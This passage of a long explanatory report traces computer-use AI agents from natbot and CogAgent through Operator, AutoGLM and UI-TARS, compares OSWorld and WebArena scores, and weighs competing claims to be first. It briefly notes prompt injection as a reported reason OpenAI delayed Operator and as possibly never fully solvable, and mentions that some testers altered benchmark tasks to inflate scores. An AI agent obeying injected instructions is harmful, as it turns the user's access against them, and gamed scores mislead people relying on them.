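The February and March dates come from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Engadget's *ChatGPT's AI agent Operator is now available for most Pro users* lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK among the countries added in February.

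On 23 May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer model that reasons at greater length before answering. The new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and before every financial transaction in OpenAI's test set. The API version for developers stayed on GPT-4o. Operator was still a research preview on a separate site in May, as it had been at launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3*.

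That changed on 17 July, when OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that many people had been asking Operator to do work that suited deep research, the company's tool for writing reports from online sources. But deep research could not click through websites or open pages that required a login. ChatGPT agent combined the two on a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-only browser, a command line and API access to other software. It could therefore look up a calendar through an API and use the screen only for the restaurant's website.

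OpenAI described this as the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. It was not OpenAI's first computer-use release, because Operator had already been doing the same thing under a different name for almost six months.

The merger also made the agent much cheaper. Plus subscribers got 40 requests for $20 a month, while Pro subscribers got 400. Demand was so high that OpenAI delayed access for Plus and Team users until the following Monday, according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High*. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait longer. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), give an August date for Enterprise and Edu.

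OpenAI kept the separate Operator site running for a few more weeks after the merger, then closed it.

### Operator's successors in 2026

ChatGPT agent is no longer available either. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to ChatGPT Work, although older text further down still describes agent mode as available. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks. The same day, it announced that it would retire its web browser, Atlas, in August.

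At first, the new product could do less on the web than Operator could in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, its remote browser worked only on public pages. If a site asked for a login or payment, the task stopped, whereas Operator handed the browser to the user. OpenAI brought back logins on some websites for Plus and Pro subscribers on 25 August, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Users enter their own credentials, as they did with Operator, and the agent still asks before it completes a reservation or payment.

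In OpenAI's desktop app for macOS and Windows, ChatGPT Work can also use local files and programs other than the browser if the user gives permission. Subscribers can now get the kind of control that OpenAI tested in CUA but left out of Operator.

Developers lost access to the original model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had set its API shutdown for 23 July, according to *Deprecation notice*, a copy of its email to customers. The model had never left preview, and OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 29 September, OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API with a browser that it hosts, so developers who use it no longer have to supply the machine. Their own applications still handle logins and control which websites the agent may visit.

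## Earlier screen-controlling systems and the question of copying

Three weeks before Anthropic's beta, the Californian start-up rabbit gave its customers an AI agent that could operate websites. Other systems had controlled screens earlier still, but most of them followed steps that a person had written, or never left the company that built them. The main candidates from before Anthropic's launch are:

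| System | Date | What it saw | What it could operate | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic process automation | Many years before 2024 | Text on the screen | Programs that its script covered | Businesses that bought it |
| ACT-1 | 14 September 2022 | A custom version of the web page | A Chrome browser | Nobody outside Adept, as far as its announcement shows |
| natbot | By 30 September 2022 | Page code, without an image | A browser | Programmers with access to GPT-3 |
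| CogAgent | December 2023 | Screenshots | Computer and Android screens, with added software | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Rabbit r1 at launch | From about 24 April 2024 | App interfaces, according to rabbit | Four services | US buyers |
| LAM playground on the r1 | 1 October 2024 | Screenshots and page code | Websites in general | All r1 owners |

### Office automation

Businesses use robotic process automation (RPA) for repetitive work such as copying figures from invoices into an accounting program. According to Liu and colleagues, the software uses character recognition to find key items on the screen, then follows a program somebody wrote by hand. It can therefore read a screen and operate the same software as an office worker.

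Robotic process automation (RPA) isn't a computer-use agent because, like a Selenium script, it doesn't choose its own steps. Its age therefore has no bearing on who released the first computer-use agent.

### Two browser experiments in September 2022

The start-up Adept wanted to build models that act in software instead of only writing text. Its *ACT-1* (2022) introduced a large model that used a Chrome extension to click, type and scroll. The model received a specially prepared version of the visible page and chose among its buttons, links and fields. In one demonstration, a single typed sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. In another, which The Decoder described, ACT-1 searched a property website for a home for a family of four.

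ACT-1 meets the definition of a computer-use agent because it worked out a series of steps from a request and carried them out in a browser. But Adept did not release it that day. The company called its post a "capability preview" and showed sped-up videos, but gave readers no way to try the model.

About two weeks later, the programmer and investor Nat Friedman published natbot, an experiment partly inspired by Adept's work. Willison (2022) explained in *nat/natbot* that the program opened a browser with Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from code, and sent a text version of the page to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 then chose what to click or type. Friedman considered natbot a flaky toy.

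Natbot is a borderline case. It used the same links and text boxes as a person would, but it worked from the page's code, not an image of the page. The broad definition allows this, and natbot's code was public, so it arguably qualifies. Any useful account of who was first therefore needs a stricter test than whether a program can sometimes click through a website, because by that test a hobby project was first by two years.

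### CogAgent's screenshots

CogAgent came much closer to the later systems. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published this 18-billion-parameter model in December 2023, and anyone could download it. It worked from screenshots alone, on computers and Android phones.

The researchers first had to make small text legible to the model. Image models of the time commonly shrank pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, which blurs most of the words on a screen. A bigger picture is expensive, because the model cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and compares every patch with every other:

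- 224 pixels a side: 16 × 16 = 256 patches
- 1,120 pixels a side: 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches.

CogAgent therefore received both sizes. The main model processed the small picture, which was enough to show the layout. A much smaller network processed the large one, and the main model used that network's output at every layer without adding 6,400 patches to its input. For a request of 100 text tokens, this reduced this part of the computation by a factor of at least (6,400 + 100) ÷ (256 + 100), or about 18, according to the researchers' formula.

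To teach CogAgent about interfaces, the researchers collected 400,000 screenshots of web pages and generated 140 million questions and answers linking parts of each screenshot to the page's code. Annotators also labelled more than 2,000 phone and computer screenshots. On two collections of recorded tasks, one for websites and one for Android, CogAgent did better than language models that read the page's code as text.

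CogAgent still produced only text. When asked how to find an apartment with free Wi-Fi, it wrote a short plan and then the next action, clicking the "Free Wi-Fi" checkbox, but somebody else's program had to do the clicking. Claude also produced only text in its developer beta, but Anthropic supplied a program that did the clicking and a desktop to do it on. Recorded tasks are also an easier test than live ones, because a wrong click doesn't change the next screenshot.

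CogAgent is best described as a component for an agent. If a model on its own counts as a computer-use agent, Zhipu released one ten months before Anthropic.

### The Rabbit r1

The r1 is an orange device, about half the size of a phone, that takes spoken requests. Rabbit announced it on 9 January 2024, as MacRumors' *CES 2024* (2024) reported. Rabbit's *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action* gave a price of $199 and promised a "Large Action Model" (LAM) that had learned to operate apps by studying how people use them. Rabbit planned to start shipping in late March but later told US customers to expect the first orders from 24 April.

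The device did much less than that announcement suggested. At launch it could use only Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney, according to Fortune (2024). Rabbit said that a model was choosing the steps, but a company could support four services with scripts written in advance. The short list therefore does little to confirm Rabbit's claim, and the April version is a doubtful case of an early computer-use agent.

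The version rabbit released that autumn is a much better candidate. In its November press release, *Teach mode is here* (2024), rabbit says that it launched LAM playground on 1 October 2024 and made it available to all r1 users. This agent could attempt tasks on any website. To buy a 12-pack of Diet Coke on Amazon, for example, it first made a rough plan to search for the drink, add it to the cart and check out. It then had to find the search bar on the page, and it revised the plan as each new page loaded.

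LAM playground used both a screenshot and the page's source code, a combination rabbit had found worked best, and acted through Playwright. The user could speak to the r1 or type a request on rabbit's website, and watch the agent work in a remote browser. Tom's Guide's *I just tested Rabbit R1’s next generation LAM* describes a vision model that takes screenshots and uses them to direct a script.

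Rabbit's LAM Playground did not work well. Android Authority's *I tried Rabbit's LAM Playground, and I'm still disappointed* reported problems with CAPTCHAs and lag. But Claude and AutoGLM also failed often at launch, so unreliability can't disqualify LAM Playground without disqualifying them too.

LAM playground fully meets the broad definition, and anyone who bought the device could use it. The 1 October date comes from rabbit itself, though Android Authority's reporter confirmed that the agent was live and usable. It worked only on websites, so it does not contradict Anthropic's claim to have been first with desktop control. It also did not give developers a model to build on.

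On 21 November rabbit added teach mode, in which a user demonstrates a task and the agent later repeats it, changing the details if necessary. Twenty testers had already recorded more than 400 lessons. Teach mode is closer to RPA than LAM playground is, because the user supplies the order of the steps.

### What the other companies were working on

Zhipu, Google, ByteDance and OpenAI all released agents within about three months of Anthropic, which raises the question of whether they copied it. A company can copy a rival's method, adopt its goal or time a launch to answer it, and each of these needs its own evidence. Knowing what each company was doing before 22 October 2024 helps in judging all three.

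OpenAI's work goes back furthest, to 2017, when its researchers published World of Bits, a platform for training agents to complete web tasks with a mouse and keyboard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, they wrote that the gap between their agents and people was still large. OpenAI later gave its computer-use project the code name "World of Bits 2".

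Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds at some tasks. Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the team had spent two or perhaps three years getting the model to that point. The interview followed the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, so this work probably began between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Chu attributed the progress since 2017 mainly to scale and guessed that OpenAI now used about 100,000 times as much computation.

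Chu was speaking afterwards about his own company's project, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But The Information, a technology news site, had reported the project on 7 February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's launch, writing that OpenAI was developing software to operate people's devices. Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024) noted that the story relied on a person with knowledge of the matter.

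The details match what OpenAI later built. McKay's *OpenAI Is Building Next-Generation AI Assistants That Can Use Your Device* quotes a passage about an agent that would perform "clicks, cursor movements, text typing and other actions". This agent would move data between documents or fill in expense reports, while another would handle tasks on the web. OpenAI could not have taken the idea from a Claude feature that was not yet public.

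Google's earlier work is harder to date. Google gave two examples of agents it hoped to offer through Gemini at its I/O conference in May 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Google preps ‘Jarvis’ AI agent that works in Chrome*. The first detailed report on its browser agent came after Anthropic's launch, on 26 October, when The Information reported that Google was developing Project Jarvis, which would take over a browser to do research, buy products and book flights. Three people with direct knowledge told the site that it was similar to what Anthropic had announced that week.

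SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing new AI that can automate web browsing tasks* (2024) reported that Google's Jarvis could interpret screenshots. *Google's latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever* (Cuthbertson, 2024) confirmed that Jarvis became Project Mariner. Google can't have conceived the project, built it and scheduled a preview in the four days after Anthropic's launch, so work on it must have started earlier. How much earlier is unclear.

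Zhipu says it began work on AutoGLM in April 2023. Its early system could only tap and swipe and often got stuck in loops, and the company spent nearly a year cataloguing the ways it failed. In November 2024 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of a year and a half of work, according to the Wallstreetcn journalist Liu. Zhang lists two earlier steps: AgentBench, a test of language models as agents, in April 2023, and AutoWebGLM, a web agent, in April 2024. Zhang dated CogAgent to August 2023, four months before its paper appeared, so these may be the dates when projects started.

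The restaurant booking in Liu and colleagues' paper helps check Zhipu's account. AutoGLM used OpenTable to request a table for 7.30 pm on 23 October 2024, about a day after Anthropic's launch. People usually book further ahead than that, so Zhipu may have recorded the booking before the launch. Even if Zhipu made the recording at the last possible moment, one day was far too little time to train a planner and a grounder.

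ByteDance probably started work on UI-TARS before Claude's computer use was released, but the public evidence for this is weaker than for the other three. UI-TARS appeared three months after Claude's computer use, so there was more time for influence. Recording its own training tasks and training the model in three phases in that time would have been fast, though perhaps not impossible for a company of ByteDance's size.

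### Whether they copied the method

The basic method predates Anthropic's system. CogAgent chose actions from screenshots in 2023, and rabbit built LAM playground by modifying WebVoyager, a published research agent. Rabbit credited WebVoyager, CogAgent and another system, Agent-E, with laying the groundwork for agents like its own. A company that wanted to build a computer-use agent in 2024 could learn the general method from research papers.

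The technical details also suggest that these companies either did not imitate Claude or changed much of its design. Google's and ByteDance's later models located clicks on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, while Claude used pixels. CogAgent had already numbered positions from 0 to 999 in 2023. Zhipu separated planning from grounding, and Mariner read page elements as well as the image.

Even the restaurant booking that OpenAI used to demonstrate Operator on OpenTable was an established test. Agent Q, a web agent from the start-up MultiOn and Stanford University, had been trained on the same website before Claude could use a computer. Its researchers gave a request for a table on 22 May 2024 as an example. They had not published their test set, so Liu and colleagues wrote 200 similar requests to test AutoGLM.

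The most specific resemblance is in the interface. Willison noticed on launch day that Operator's was very similar to the one in Anthropic's October demonstration, with a chat panel on the left and the agent's screen on the right. OpenAI's designers had had time to see that demonstration. But the layout is an obvious way to let someone talk to an agent and watch it work, and Mariner also explained its actions in a pane next to the web page, so the similarity is at most evidence that OpenAI borrowed a layout.

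One company may have borrowed smaller technical ideas from another. OpenAI and Google published little about how they trained their agents, so outsiders can't compare the methods closely. But shared research is a much better explanation for the central technique than copying from Anthropic.

### Whether they adopted the goal

Anthropic did not originate the goal either. Adept wrote in 2022 that the clearest way to think of general intelligence was a system that could do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". OpenAI had been pursuing a version of that idea since 2017. If one company took the goal from another, Anthropic is as likely to have been the follower. It could have read the February 2024 report about OpenAI, though nothing suggests that the report led it to build computer use.

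Anthropic influenced what counted as a good result, since Qin and colleagues at ByteDance compared UI-TARS with Claude's published score on OSWorld. Liu and colleagues had also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but as an ordinary model on Android tasks, without the new computer-use feature. Researchers routinely compare their systems with the best ones available, so ByteDance's comparison shows that it was paying attention to Claude, but not that it chose its project because of Claude.

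Journalists also used Claude as a reference point. Fast Company's *Google’s new AI projects aren’t ready for the masses yet. Good!* explained Mariner partly by comparing it with Anthropic's feature. Being early made Anthropic's product the point of comparison, even for companies that had been working on the same thing for years.

### Whether they chose their dates to answer a rival

Influence is most plausible in launch dates, because a company can move an announcement much faster than it can build an agent. But direct evidence is scarce, because companies seldom explain how they pick a date.

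Zhipu launched AutoGLM three days after Anthropic's beta. It may have brought the announcement forward to benefit from the attention, or the timing may have been a coincidence. The plugin was already in two browser stores and the phone agent was ready for testers, so Zhipu had actual products behind the announcement.

Google seems to have kept to its own timetable. The Information's sources said in October that the company wanted to preview Jarvis as early as December, alongside its next Gemini model, and it did. Google's safety concerns explain its choice of who could use Mariner better than they explain the release date. Jaclyn Konzelmann told Fast Company that it was important at this stage "to keep the human front and center". Mariner could fill a shopping cart but could not yet place the order. Google's Helen King said that most testers were already familiar with AI, and that the company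 would need a broader mix later.

OpenAI is the only company reported to have delayed its agent. In early January 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had held Operator back because of prompt injection. Landymore noted in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* that some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since Anthropic knew about the danger but had mostly just advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

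OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba made the same criticism in public, saying that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for a release like Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024).

This explanation is uncertain because the claim of a delay comes from unnamed sources, and safety is a flattering reason for being late. Bloomberg also reported in November that OpenAI's executives were planning a January launch, and Operator came out in January. If OpenAI postponed it, it had probably done so by mid-November. The developer version was more clearly late. Bloomberg's sources expected an API at launch, but OpenAI did not offer one until March.

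The safety explanation is believable in part, because it fits OpenAI's monitor for prompt injections and its limited first release. OpenAI wrote at launch that it was "starting small" to ensure a safe rollout. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) also reported safety as the reason for the slow release. But OpenAI can't have been waiting for a complete solution to prompt injection, because almost a year later it said the problem might never be fully solved, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

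ByteDance released UI-TARS two days before OpenAI released Operator. The press had been reporting since November that OpenAI planned a January release, and repeated this on 7 January, so ByteDance could have aimed for an earlier date. ByteDance was still uploading the weights of its largest model the day after the UI-TARS release, which may mean that it rushed to be first or just that very large files take time to upload.

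On 23 January, the day Operator launched, Zhipu also opened GLM-PC to the public and the start-up Perplexity released an assistant for Android phones. Chinese New Year fell on 29 January, which gave ByteDance and Zhipu another reason to publish when they did.

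## How well the agents worked at launch

At launch, none of the agents could use a computer nearly as reliably as a person. On OSWorld, the benchmark that allows the most direct comparison, OpenAI's model completed 38.1% of the tasks, ByteDance's 24.6% and Anthropic's 22.0%, while people completed about 72.4%. These are the companies' best published scores, and OpenAI's lead is partly explained by its model being given more steps than the others. Zhipu and Google did not publish OSWorld scores when they launched AutoGLM and Project Mariner.

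### How the benchmarks work

An OSWorld task starts with a configuration file that prepares a virtual machine, for example by opening a photo in an image editor. The agent receives an instruction such as "Could you tone down the brightness of my photo?" and works until it stops or runs out of steps. A script then checks the relevant files or settings, according to the *OSWorld* project page. Only the final state of the machine counts, so the agent can take any route. A few tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by reporting that they can't be done.

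The current version has 361 tasks in programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a paper from a Huawei team, counts 93 that involve more than one program.

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites that the testers host themselves, including a shop, a forum and a map. One task is to find the best-selling product of 2022 in the shop's records. The content of the copies doesn't change, so the correct answer stays the same.

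WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps, so answers can change from week to week and some tasks stop working. A language model usually grades the results.

The two phone benchmarks run on simulated Android devices. AndroidLab covers system functions and English-language apps that work offline, which makes its results easier to reproduce. AndroidWorld uses a program to check the state of the phone after each task.

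Few of the launches overlap on any one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Where the tasks run | Agents with published launch results |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Linux desktop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UI-TARS, OpenAI's CUA |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | CUA; AutoGLM on a 165-task version |
| WebVoyager | Live websites | Project Mariner, CUA, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
| AndroidLab | Simulated phone | AutoGLM |
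| AndroidWorld | Simulated phone | UI-TARS, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |

### OSWorld scores and step budgets

When an agent reaches its step limit, the script grades whatever the agent has done so far, so a slow agent can fail a task it was doing correctly.

Anthropic reported that Claude scored 14.9% in the screenshot-only category, almost twice the next-best system's 7.8%, and 22.0% "when afforded more steps". It did not give the number of steps. Qin and colleagues treated the two scores as 15-step and 50-step results when they compared UI-TARS with Claude.

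OpenAI allowed its agent many more steps. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives a default maximum of 200 steps and mentions no exception for OSWorld. The browser company Steel lists a score of 32.6% for the same agent with 50 steps, a figure it took from a paper on a competing agent, Agent S2.

| Step budget | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UI-TARS-72B | OpenAI's CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.9% | 22.7% | – |
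| 50 | 22.0% | 24.6% | 32.6% |
| 200 | – | – | 38.1% |

UI-TARS was 7.8 percentage points ahead of Claude when both agents had 15 steps, but only 2.6 points ahead when they had 50. The extra steps raised Claude's score by 7.1 points and UI-TARS's by 1.9.

OpenAI's score of 38.1% is 16.1 points above Claude's best score and 13.5 above UI-TARS's. At 50 steps each, OpenAI's lead shrinks to 10.6 and 8.0 points. Its larger step budget therefore accounts for 5.5 points, about a third of the lead over Claude and two-fifths of the lead over UI-TARS. OpenAI published a chart of its score at different budgets, with Claude's results marked on it.

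Extra steps take time, and an agent that needs 200 of them may take far longer than a person would wait. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks and found that 75% to 94% of the delay came from planning and reflection, both of which involve calls to a language model.

Besides the difference in budget, OpenAI moved the desktop's dock to the right side of the screen, which it found improved the score slightly. It gave the model the machine's password and advised it to copy and paste text if typing errors seemed likely. It also told the model not to ask for confirmation because nobody would be watching, so the benchmark tested a less cautious agent than the one Operator's subscribers used.

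### A rerun under the same conditions

By 2025, even two OSWorld scores with the same step budget were hard to compare. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's developers collected and fixed more than 300 problems. Websites had changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous. For example, one task asked for two data files to be joined without specifying what to do with the second header row, so a reasonable answer could fail. Some testers had also altered tasks to get higher scores.

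About ten people worked on the repairs for roughly two months. Anthropic, ByteDance and OpenAI were among the companies that had reported problems. XLANG Lab then ran many of the models itself. These are the results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official scores:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
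| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |

OpenAI's lead over UI-TARS was now 2.0 points with 15 steps, 5.5 with 50 and 3.4 with 100. OpenAI's model did no better with 100 steps than with 50, so extra steps alone are less likely to explain its original 38.1%. OpenAI's own prompts and set-up may have helped.

The rerun differed from the launch tests because XLANG Lab had changed some of the tasks, tested the version of CUA that OpenAI sold to developers, and written its own programs to connect the models to the desktop. The results don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's launch model.

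OpenAI's 31.3% was also an average of very different results across types of task. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that the model completed 70.8% of operating-system tasks, 23.0% of office-software tasks and 15.8% of workflows that spanned several programs. In early 2025, users could fairly safely leave it to change a setting, but usually not to move figures from a spreadsheet into a report.

### Results on the web

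OpenAI reported that its agent completed 58.1% of tasks on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager. The best earlier agents with the same general screen-and-mouse interface had reached 36.2% and 56.0%, but agents built specifically for browsers had already reached 57.1% and 87.0%. People completed 78.2% of WebArena tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that most WebVoyager tasks were relatively simple.

Project Mariner had scored 83.5% on WebVoyager the month before, with a single agent working on each task. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called this a state-of-the-art result. Mariner's score was 3.5 points below OpenAI's, but the two companies did not run the same test. OpenAI removed 35 tasks that no longer worked, used GPT-4o to grade the rest, and warned that results from different times "may not be directly comparable". Google didn't specify in its announcement which tasks it used or who graded them.

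AutoGLM's 55.2% and OpenAI's 58.1% on WebArena are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues used a 165-task version whose answers and grading rules people had checked by hand. OpenAI used the original, where a faulty rule could mark a correct answer wrong.

Both agents also had help with the websites. AutoGLM had practised on them during training, and OpenAI gave its agent a page of tips for each site. For the shop's records, the tips included which menu produced the reports and what dates to enter to cover the site's whole history. Hints can matter a great deal, as the two versions of OpenAI's concert hall request showed. Because of this help, neither score is good evidence of how the agent would do on an unfamiliar website.

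The difference is also too small to mean much. For a 55.2% score on 165 tasks, a rough estimate of the standard error is:

√(0.552 × 0.448 ÷ 165) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

The two scores differ by 2.9 points, so a slightly different selection of tasks could have reversed their order. AutoGLM's score rose to 59.1%, above OpenAI's, when Zhipu gave it a second attempt, but OpenAI's model had only one attempt.

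### Restaurant bookings and phones

AutoGLM's highest score was 96.2%, for booking restaurant tables on the live OpenTable website. Liu and colleagues compare this with 81.7% for the web agent Agent Q and 62.6% for GPT-4o. AutoGLM had trained on this site too, and people judged whether each booking was correct. AutoGLM and Agent Q probably faced different requests, because Zhipu had written its own 200. Zhipu also seems not to have counted exactly 200 attempts, since 96.2% of 200 is 192.4.

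A narrow test like this shows that an agent can become dependable at one task on one site. It is weak evidence about browsing in general, since almost every request consists of a restaurant, a date, a time and a number of people.

Zhipu reported that AutoGLM completed 36.2% of the phone tasks in AndroidLab, ahead of GPT-4o with 31.2% and the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 29.0%. It reported a much higher score, 89.7%, on common tasks in seven Chinese phone apps, such as ordering a coconut latte with half sugar, checking the delivery status of a shirt and booking a bus ticket from Zhuhai to Guangzhou.

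Zhipu chose the requests for the second test itself. Its evaluators watched each attempt and classed it as a success, a partial success or a failure. Human graders can recognise a correct result that a script would miss, but they may be lenient, especially with their own company's product. The choice of tasks probably explains more of the 53.5-point gap between the two scores than the grading does, since the second test used common requests in apps Zhipu had designed the agent to use. The higher score is more relevant to someone who only wants coffee delivered in Beijing, though a journalist's brief trial of the app went much less smoothly.

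UI-TARS scored 46.6% on AndroidWorld and AutoGLM scored 36.2% on AndroidLab, but these scores are not directly comparable. Both companies also compared their agents with GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. UI-TARS beat GPT-4o by 12.1 points on AndroidWorld, and AutoGLM beat it by 5.0 points on AndroidLab. This slightly favours UI-TARS, but the tasks differed, and the two companies may not have run GPT-4o in the same way.

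### Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and its rivals

In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored higher than the leading alternatives on WebVoyager, AndroidWorld and Online-Mind2Web, another set of tasks on live websites. It also said the model had the shortest delays. In tests on Online-Mind2Web with Browserbase's software, the model was more than 70% accurate and took about 225 seconds per task.

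Google's comparison combined scores that companies had reported for their own models, tests by Browserbase and tests Google ran itself. Browserbase's involvement makes the comparison more credible than one by Google alone. But Browserbase was also hosting the public demonstration of Google's model, so it was not disinterested.

All three benchmarks test browser or phone use, not desktop control, for which Google had not yet optimised its model. A desktop comparison would have looked different. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released eight days earlier, later completed 62.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in the official run.

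Web scores also call for caution more generally. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of these agents, cites 2025 research by Xue and colleagues that found evaluation problems had inflated the reported success of web agents, and a later study that found claims based on a single run unreliable. Most launch announcements gave one number for each benchmark and did not mention how much it varied between runs.

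### Whether the earlier agents were better

Anthropic launched its agent three months before ByteDance and OpenAI and had the lowest OSWorld score of the three. But release dates don't explain the scores well. ByteDance's UI-TARS and OpenAI's Operator came out two days apart, and OpenAI's model still scored 8.0 points higher with 50 steps.

OpenAI's lead on desktops did not last long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, beat OpenAI's model at every budget in the rerun. By the end of October 2025, the best official OSWorld-Verified scores for the companies' own computer-use models were:

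| Company | Model | Score | Step budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 |
| ByteDance | UI-TARS-2 | 53.1% | 100 |
| Zhipu, with Tsinghua University | AutoGLM-OS-9B | 48.0% | 50 |
| OpenAI | computer-use-preview | 31.3% | 50 |

The table has no entry for a Google computer-use model. OpenAI's entry was an old model by then, and the table does not include the newer agent in ChatGPT. Zhipu's model could also run code, which the other three did not do in these tests. The table is therefore a poor guide to which company had the best product that autumn, but it does show how quickly the order at launch changed.

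### OSWorld in late 2026

The best agents now score higher on OSWorld than people did. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5, using only the screen, completed 86.0% of the verified tasks in August 2026. That is 71.1 points more than Anthropic's first result, less than two years earlier, but the comparison is inexact because the benchmark has been repaired. OpenAI reported 78.7% for GPT-5.5, according to a table by R&D World (2026).

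Agents that can also run code have scored higher. One from the company Intelligence Indeed leads the official list with 90.2%. In November, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, a paper from Huawei, reported 93.5%, which is not an official entry. Its agent uses Claude Opus 5, which scores 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent, so the program around the model added about ten points. That program checks whether a task is possible before starting, keeps track of unsaved work and sends the model a new screenshot of the window after each click.

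Step budgets matter much less than they did at launch. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for an Alibaba model that was allowed up to 100 steps per task but used only 14.2 on average, fewer than the 15 UI-TARS was allowed in its shorter test. The steps are not quite equivalent, since the Alibaba model can take several actions in one step and averaged 18.8 actions per task. The Huawei team's budget of 100 covered only actions on the screen, so reading files and running commands did not count toward it.

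OSWorld 2.0, a harder version, leaves more room for improvement. It divides each task into checkpoints, and strict scoring counts only tasks where the agent passes all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% this way, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). With partial credit, it scored 77.9% in Anthropic's results, which the site Tabbit reproduced.

On this version, too, agents do better when they don't have to do everything through the screen. *OpenGCUA* (2026) tested eight models, first with screen actions alone and then in a system that also let them run code. Their average score with partial credit rose from 45.3 to 64.9, and all eight needed fewer steps.

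## Who was first, and by how long

Anthropic was the first of the five companies to release a computer-use agent, on 22 October 2024, and Zhipu followed three days later. This order counts a model as an agent if its developer also supplies a working program to run it. If only finished products count, Zhipu was first and Anthropic was last. Both companies have claimed to be first, but at different things.

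### What the companies claimed

Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". Each qualifier removes a possible rival:

- "Frontier" excludes smaller models, such as Zhipu's original CogAgent, which anyone could download ten months earlier.
- "Model" excludes finished products, such as the web agent rabbit had given its customers three weeks earlier.
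- "Public beta" excludes systems that only staff or chosen testers could use, such as OpenAI's agent at the time.

No earlier release contradicts this claim, partly because "frontier" has no agreed boundary.

In a December 2025 post on AutoGLM, Zhipu wrote that the industry regarded the October 2024 version as "the world's first AI Agent with true Phone Use capabilities". "Phone Use" excludes Claude's beta, which Anthropic had designed for desktops, and "Agent" excludes a model that comes without a program to carry out its commands.

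"True" is the vaguest of these words. The post also describes that version as able to complete "a full operation chain on a real device", so Zhipu may have meant to exclude agents that worked only on simulated phones or could manage only a few taps. The post names nobody in the industry who held this view. TechNode's *Zhipu AI open sources AutoGLM, an AI agent model* (2025) similarly describes AutoGLM as the first agent to show "stable on-device" phone use. "Stable" is a generous description, because the agent had booked a reporter's hotel room for 30 days instead of two.

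In August 2025, Xu wrote that Zhipu had launched "the world's first mobile agent" with AutoGLM 2.0, and Gong made the same claim about a "mobile phone agent". Taken literally, both claims are wrong, because Zhipu had released its own phone agent 299 days earlier. Gong's article mentions that AutoGLM 1.0 could handle some tasks on a phone, "but only within limited scenarios". Zhang called the new version the first "mobile-first" agent application running entirely on homegrown models, but the 2024 phone agent already met both conditions. Public access and the cloud phone were new in August.

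The broadest claim dates from January 2026, when Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong. The press release, *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (PR Newswire, 2026), credits the company with "the world's first device-control AI agent". A desktop computer is also a device, so this claim conflicts with Anthropic's. It can be true only if Claude was not an agent, or if Zhipu meant one of its older research systems.

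OpenAI and Google did not claim to be first when they launched. OpenAI called Operator "one of our first agents", and Google promoted its benchmark results instead.

### The case for Anthropic

The case for Anthropic has three premises, each open to an objection:

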